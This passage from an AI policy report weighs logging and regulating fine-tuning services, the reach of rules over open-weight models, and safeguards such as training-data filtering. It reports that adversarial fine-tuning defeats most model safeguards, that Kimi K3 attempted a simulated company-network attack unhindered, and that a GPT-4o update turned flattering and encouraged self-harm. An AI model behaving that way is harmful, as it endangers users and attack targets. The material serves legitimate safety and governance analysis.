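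Congress has considered related bills. U.S. Congress' *To require know your customer rules for United States cloud computing companies* (2026), a House draft from January, would revive identity checks to find out whether certain foreign entities are training AI models in American data centres. The Remote Access Security Act would let the government apply export controls to computing that customers rent remotely. It passed the House in January and was awaiting a Senate vote at the end of July, according to Freshfields' *Remote Access or Remote Possibility?* (2026).

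The Senate version could miss many fine-tuning services. *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, a brief from the think tank IAPS, points out that this version covers customers who rent raw computing power, but not those who train on a platform that manages the machines for them. IAPS proposes adding any service that lets a customer "develop, train, fine-tune, or operate" an AI model.

The government has meanwhile tightened controls on chip exports. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) announced a rule meant to stop companies from using foreign data centres to get round export restrictions. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that since 19 November, exporters have needed a licence to supply advanced chips if they know that a data centre will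 use them to provide significant computing power to companies headquartered in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. The threshold for significant computing power is roughly that of 760 Nvidia H100 chips.

Data centres now have a strong reason to find out where their customers are based, though the rule is based on computing power and creates no record of what anyone trains. American measures like this one could help a government enforce export controls, but a fine-tuning log would still need its own law.

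### Objections to keeping records

#### Private data and trade secrets

A full archive would contain patients' notes, legal files and companies' internal documents. Keeping a second copy of the hospital's ward notes for years would be hard to justify under the EU's data protection law, which requires organisations to keep personal data no longer than necessary. Hacker and Holweg think uploading training datasets to a shared repository is impractical because of their size and sensitivity. Sensitivity is a problem for both original developers and the hospital. Size is a problem for developers with trillions of tokens, but the hospital's data would fit on a cheap memory stick.

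Hashes remove most of the exposure, but an attacker can still recover short, predictable examples by hashing every possibility until one matches. If each example is a patient number followed by a diagnosis, 10 million patient numbers and 1,000 diagnoses give 10 billion combinations, which a fast computer can try in seconds or minutes. The customer can prevent this by adding a long random string to each example before hashing it and keeping the strings secret until an investigation.

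Hashing examples separately also helps when a patient asks the hospital to delete her data. The hospital can remove her notes, and an investigator can still verify the other 19,999 examples.

Hacker and Holweg suggest that the developer of an original model could protect its trade secrets by showing its evidence to a neutral third-party expert bound by a confidentiality agreement. This would also work for a fine-tuner, since a rival suing it would receive the expert's findings without seeing the data.

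#### Surveillance

Williams and colleagues warn that requiring companies to monitor model modifications could encourage widespread surveillance. A government with access to every fine-tuning job could learn which newspapers were training models on leaked documents, or which campaign groups were preparing cases against it.

*Closing the Remote Access Loop* answers a similar complaint about cloud companies by comparing them with banks. It argues that banks identify customers and report suspicious activity without putting customers' finances under surveillance. The comparison is fair for a check of a customer's name and address, but weaker for a log of activity. A bank that reports a suspicious payment does reveal part of a customer's finances, and the 2024 proposal would have made cloud companies record every login by a foreign customer.

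A better safeguard is to keep the records with the service and let officials open them only after an incident. The law could require a court order or a documented report of serious harm, limit the search to the model in question and tell the customer about it afterwards. Officials could not then browse the logs for early signs of trouble, but automated matching could provide some early warning. A regulator could send services the hashes of datasets known to cause harm, and each service would report only the matches. Someone who reworded the examples would avoid a match, so this would mainly catch people who reuse a harmful dataset without knowing what it does.

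#### Theft of the archive

A large archive of private datasets and finished models would attract thieves, and some of the models might be dangerous in themselves. To guard against theft of customer records, the 2024 proposal required safeguards such as encryption and restricted access to employees who needed it. Leaving the data with customers would protect it better, because a thief who broke into the service would find hashes instead of patients' notes. The finished models can reproduce fragments of their training data, so a service should still encrypt them and delete them on schedule.

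How long to keep the records is a matter of judgement, but two years, as in the American proposal, could be too short for a lawsuit. A claim under the EU's product liability directive can normally arise up to ten years after a product reaches the market, and Hacker and Holweg note that a substantial modification restarts that period. Hashes, settings and test results take up little space and reveal little, so a service could keep them for the full ten years. It could delete the finished model a year or two after the customer stops using it, unless someone has reported harm.

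#### Cost and unread records

Storage would cost very little. If each of the 92,000 fine-tunes a year in the licensing estimate used as much data as the hospital's, about 120 megabytes, a year's data would total about 11 terabytes. At $0.02 per gigabyte per month, storing it would cost about $220 a month. Storing full copies of all 92,000 models would cost about $29,000 a month if each were the size of the hospital's.

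People's time would cost more. If each customer spent 15 minutes describing a model's purpose and deployment, that would take 23,000 hours a year, or about 13 full-time jobs. Approving every model would take far longer. A service can fill in most of the other fields automatically. Identity checks are a separate expense. Most companies and groups that commented on early plans for the American rule expected substantial compliance costs, and some doubted that the checks would work, since skilled attackers know how to evade them.

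A log meant for investigations can still be useful if hardly anyone reads most of its records, just as flight recorders are useful even though most aircraft land safely. But faults in unread records can go unnoticed. Customers may leave fields blank, or a software fault may stop the hashes from being saved, and nobody would notice until the clinics' patient complains.

Random audits would catch this cheaply. If a share e of a service's records has serious errors and an auditor checks n of them at random, the chance of finding at least one bad record is approximately

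1 − (1 − e)^n.

If 10% of records contain errors, checking 50 gives a 99.5% chance of finding at least one error. The auditor would need to check that the records are accurate as well as complete. For a few jobs in each sample, the service should have to load the stored model, rerun the recorded test and get a similar score.

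## Can rules on fine-tuning reach models whose weights are public?

Rules on fine-tuning can only partly reach models whose weights are public. No rule can reliably reach someone who downloads a model, fine-tunes it at home and shows the result to nobody. A law can still reach the developer that releases the weights, the websites that distribute modified versions, and the businesses that offer them to the public. Developers can also make a model harder to misuse before they release it, but the most successful method so far works only against some dangers.

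### The objection

A fine-tuning service can check its customers, but nobody checks a person who trains downloaded weights in private, and people who expect to fail a check have the most reason to train that way. By this argument, rules for services would burden harmless customers, such as a hospital, and miss a person planning an attack.

Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, add that nobody can withdraw a model once its weights are public. In 2025, outsiders found that an update had made GPT-4o too flattering and prone to encourage self-harm, so OpenAI restored the previous version. It could not do that with its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, which people download over 3 million times a month.

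The objection is right about private fine-tuning. How much that matters depends on how capable the public models are and how cheaply people can modify them.

### How capable are open-weight models?

According to *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026), the best open-weight model was about three months behind the best closed ones on 3 December 2026. Raschka measures the gap by taking an open model's score on an index of general ability and finding when a publicly available closed model first reached it. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was 93 days behind by this measure. The best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind.

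Other estimates are longer. Epoch AI, a research group, puts the average gap since January 2026 at four months. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a gap of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten months on private ones. Developers can train on public test questions more easily than on private ones, so public tests may understate the gap.

Leading open-weight models trail the frontier by a similar margin in hacking ability. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), puts the gap at four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* finds a similar gap for GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai.

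A lag of a few months offers little protection if the older abilities are already dangerous. In July 2026 the British institute and its American counterpart, CAISI, tested Kimi K3, the predecessor of K3.1 Pro. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 completed 17 steps on average, compared with 28.5 for the most capable American models, and finished the whole attack in one of ten attempts. The simulated network had no active defenders, so a real one would be harder to attack. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attack. The Decoder quotes the British institute's warning that open models create "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse".

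Modifying a small model costs very little. The hospital's job would take one chip about an hour and cost roughly $2 at the rental price assumed earlier. Casper and colleagues estimate that thousands of steps of fine-tuning may take minutes and cost tens of dollars.

The strongest open models need much more hardware. Kimi K3's weights are 1.4 terabytes, according to Forkast, so a fine-tuner would need about ten chips with 141 gigabytes of memory each just to hold them. Few people own that much hardware, but at $3 per chip per hour, renting 16 such chips costs $48 an hour. "Anyone with modest hardware" is accurate for small models, but a private fine-tuner working on the largest ones probably has to rent chips from someone.

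### Where else could a rule apply?

| Point of control | What it can see | What it can stop |
|---|---|---|
| Developer deciding whether to release weights | The original model, its training data and test results | Public access, until the first download |
| Model hub | Uploaded files, descriptions and download counts | Further downloads from that site |
| Cloud company | The customer, the chips and the hours used | The customer's account, but not training elsewhere |
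| Owner of the copyright licence | Breaches that it finds or hears about | Use by businesses worth suing |
| Whoever deploys the modified model | Its purpose, users' requests and complaints | The product or service |

#### The decision to release

Before release, the developer controls every copy of the model. A government could require the developer to fine-tune the model for dangerous tasks, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss, and publish the results. Casper and colleagues knew of no other frontier open-weight model whose developer had reported such a test before release. They also suggest staged release, in which a developer gives a small group access first and watches for unexpected uses. Staged release can easily fail if the group receives the weights themselves, as happened when Meta's LLaMA weights leaked within a week.

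A rule in one country would leave other countries' models available. According to Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), the US government debated a ban on open weights and decided against it. By Raschka's figures, a ban that covered only American developers would have removed Amazon Ergo but left the more capable Kimi K3.1 Pro available.

A government can also influence release decisions through incentives. The EU's AI Act exempts open-source models from some duties, but its definition of "open source" is unclear. *Modeling the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation* (Qiu, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) presents a mathematical model of a regulator that sets this definition, a developer that decides how openly to release an AI model, and a company that fine-tunes it. Either a higher penalty or a stricter definition may change the developer's decision more, depending on how good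 the original AI model is. The result is theoretical, but it suggests one fixed exemption would affect strong and weak models differently.

#### Model hubs

Hubs such as Hugging Face can remove a model that breaks their rules. Casper and colleagues report that hubs can struggle to find such models reliably, because there are so many models, their designs differ, and new ones keep arriving. Testing them all would be expensive.

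A hub could start by testing the models people download most. In the August figures given earlier, 1.5% of repositories accounted for 99.2% of downloads. If the same share applied to the 3.2 million models listed in October, the hub could cover nearly all downloads by testing about 48,000 models.

Tools that infer a model's ancestry from its weights could help a hub find renamed copies of a model it has removed. Neither removal nor ancestry tools would reach private copies or sites that refuse to cooperate.

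#### Licence terms

A developer can prohibit certain uses in the copyright licence. Epoch AI classes Google's Gemma 4 31B as open-weight with restricted use, for example, and Z.ai's GLM-5 as unrestricted. Forkast reports that Moonshot released Kimi K3 under a modified version of the permissive MIT licence. *Kimi K3 weights are open (with an asterisk)* describes the terms as restrictive.

Licence terms mainly influence companies that have lawyers and something to lose. Someone building a weapon will not be deterred by a breach of copyright, and a victim usually cannot sue under a licence between two other parties. A licence that banned weapons research would also fail the standard definition of open source, which Mozilla reproduces, because that definition forbids discrimination against "fields of endeavor". The developer might then lose legal exemptions that depend on being open source.

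#### The person who deploys the model

A business that offers a modified model to the public has to be visible to its customers, so a regulator can usually find it too. Colorado's new law and the EU's rules on high-risk systems apply at the stage when a product is offered, so they cover a recruitment tool whether its maker used a fine-tuning service or a downloaded model. They do little about a person who modifies a model for private use.

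### Safeguards built in before release

#### Filtering the training data

A model that never learned hazardous material has less for a fine-tuner to bring back. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this by training 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens. A program searched each document for terms associated with biological threats. One filter removed every document with two or more of these terms, about 8% of the pre-training documents. A milder version used a classifier to review flagged documents from the final stage of training and keep the harmless ones. The full filter, with both the term search and the classifier, used less than 1% of the training compute.

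The team measured hazardous knowledge with harmless questions on related biology. The filtered models did much worse on these than an unfiltered model, and in one format they did no better than chance. Their scores on unrelated subjects did not drop.

The researchers then fine-tuned the filtered models on the missing material. The models withstood up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens, over ten times as much as models with safeguards added after pre-training could. But 300 million tokens is only about 1/1,800 of the original training data. The longest test took about 17 hours on two chips, which would cost roughly $100 at $3 per chip per hour.

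The need for computing power is therefore a weak barrier, as O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge. They think the need for data may be a stronger one. The texts and questions used in their tests came from a project that cost over $200,000, and genuinely dangerous material might be harder to obtain. It is uncertain how much protection this gives, because researchers do not yet understand how the effort spent on such data affects the result.

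Filtering also kept working after ordinary fine-tuning. Training the filtered models on harmless Wikipedia text did not increase their knowledge of hazardous biology, while a safeguard the team had added after pre-training quickly stopped working. Filtering would help a careful fine-tuner, such as the maker of the study assistant, who might otherwise weaken the original developer's safeguards by accident.

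The method was tested on small models that were less capable than commercial ones of the same size. Filtering limits what a model knows but not how well it uses information it is given, so the team recommends other safeguards as well. It also seems to work for technical knowledge but not for tendencies such as toxicity, which a model can show without knowing any particular facts. Removing texts about pathogens would not stop a model from becoming hostile after training on insecure code.

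A more precise filter may do less damage to useful knowledge. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed individual tokens from the training data instead of whole documents. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject and trained models with up to 1.8 billion parameters. The largest filtered model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the compute. When they removed whole documents, the figure was about 1/30. The effect grew with the size of the model. Filtering was also ten times more robust to adversarial fine-tuning than a leading method of removing knowledge after training.

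If that trend continues in much larger models, filtering could become one of the better protections for open weights. But somebody has to decide what to remove, because a model trained without any medical text would be useless to the hospital, and one trained without any virology would be useless to a vaccine laboratory.

#### Moonshot's cut to hacking ability

Moonshot tried something similar on a leading commercial model. Constantin (2026) reports in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that the company removed material on cyberattacks from the training data before the open release. On Moonshot's own test of exploiting real software flaws, the released version solved 81% of tasks, compared with 90.5% for a version trained with that material and 33.3% for the earlier Kimi K3.

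The cuts therefore removed 9.5 of the 57.2 percentage points that the new model would have gained, or about a sixth. DeepSeek's open model, V4.1-Flash, scored 85.7% on the same test, so the cuts did not lower the best hacking ability available to the public. The new model was tested as released, so its scores do not show how much of the lost ability fine-tuning could restore.

Two things may explain why the effect was so much smaller than in *Deep Ignorance*. Kimi K3.1 Pro builds on Kimi K3 with further training, so it probably kept K3's existing knowledge. Attacking software also requires many of the same skills as writing and defending it, and Casper and colleagues list such overlapping skills as an unsolved problem for filtering. Moonshot could hardly have removed all of these skills and still sold a good programming model.

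#### Training safeguards to last

Developers can also train a finished model so that its safeguards resist later fine-tuning. Casper and colleagues note that papers proposing such methods often report resistance to thousands of fine-tuning steps or more, but that the best methods last only several hundred when other researchers test them. In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested 21 open-weight models, some with such defences, and found that current defences largely fail.

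Developers do not know how to build safeguards that survive fine-tuning, so they could not comply with a law that required them now. A more realistic law would require developers to measure and publish how well their safeguards hold up after fine-tuning, although they would first need an agreed test.

### What partial rules can still achieve

The objection is weakest for people who weaken a model's refusals by accident, because they have no reason to hide. They would benefit from a test at a fine-tuning service or, if they use downloaded weights, from a warning and a standard test supplied by the original developer.

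Commercial fine-tuners are also easier to reach than the objection implies. A company selling a medical chatbot needs customers, insurance and a bank account, and risks losing all of them if it ignores the law. It may well prefer a model with proper test records, even if an unchecked one is free.

Large-scale distribution depends on public websites. Hawkins and colleagues found that users had downloaded deepfake models nearly 15 million times from a single site. One man with an adapter on his laptop can still seriously harm the woman it depicts, but removing the adapter from a popular site prevents thousands of other people from using it against her.

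Partial rules are much less useful against a catastrophe that one person could cause. A rule that closed 60% of the routes to deepfake tools might prevent a good share of the abuse, because many users would not bother to look for another route. But someone determined to build a biological weapon needs only one open route, so for that kind of danger, testing and filtering before release matter far more than checks on fine-tuning services.

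### The case for open modification

Limiting access to weights would also hinder people who study and repair models. Casper and colleagues note that the release of DeepSeek R1 allowed independent safety research on a model close to the frontier. Cao and colleagues needed open weights to study how fine-tuned models stop refusing harmful requests, and Han and Takahashi needed them to calculate a repair that anyone could attach.

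Open models also put pressure on prices. Interconnects, a newsletter about open models, counts four substantive providers of closed models, compared with many of open ones. It also describes very large savings once an open model can do a given task. In September 2026, Mozilla put the best open model three points behind the leading closed model, at 60% of the price.

Some users who have not had to ask permission would struggle to find a commercial alternative. Mozilla gives the example of a broadcaster in the far north of New Zealand that builds speech models for te reo Māori, a language with almost no commercial market. In East Africa, farmers identify cassava diseases with a model that runs on a phone without a signal.

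These are good reasons not to license every fine-tune, but they are weaker objections to removing abusive models from hubs, because that would not affect the broadcaster or the farmers. Rules on release are a harder case because, if pre-release tests led developers to keep their best models closed, outside researchers would lose access as well as attackers.

### Do restrictions push users towards open weights?

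Stricter rules for services could backfire if customers moved to open weights, where nobody checks the result. Suppose 5% of the models from a service have a serious safety fault under its existing voluntary checks. A new law cuts that to 4%, but some customers leave and fine-tune on their own, where the rate is 10%. If a share x of customers leaves, the overall rate is

4% × (1 − x) + 10% × x.

The overall rate exceeds the original 5% once more than a sixth of customers leave. The percentages are invented to illustrate that a law with small benefits could do harm even if most customers stayed. If the law cut the rate to 2% instead, more than a third of customers would have to leave before it made things worse.

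It is uncertain how many customers would leave in practice. OpenAI's closure of its fine-tuning service is a poor test, because its customers can keep using their existing models for now, move to Microsoft, or give a newer model better instructions instead of training it. Growth in the use of open models does not settle the question either, because lower prices and better performance would attract users without any new restriction.

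Researchers could run a better test by following OpenAI's fine-tuning customers after the final cut-off in January 2027 and comparing them with similar customers of Microsoft, whose service remains open. If many more of OpenAI's former customers than Microsoft's began training open-weight models, the closure would be the likely cause. Researchers would also need to check whether the customers who switched still tested their models.
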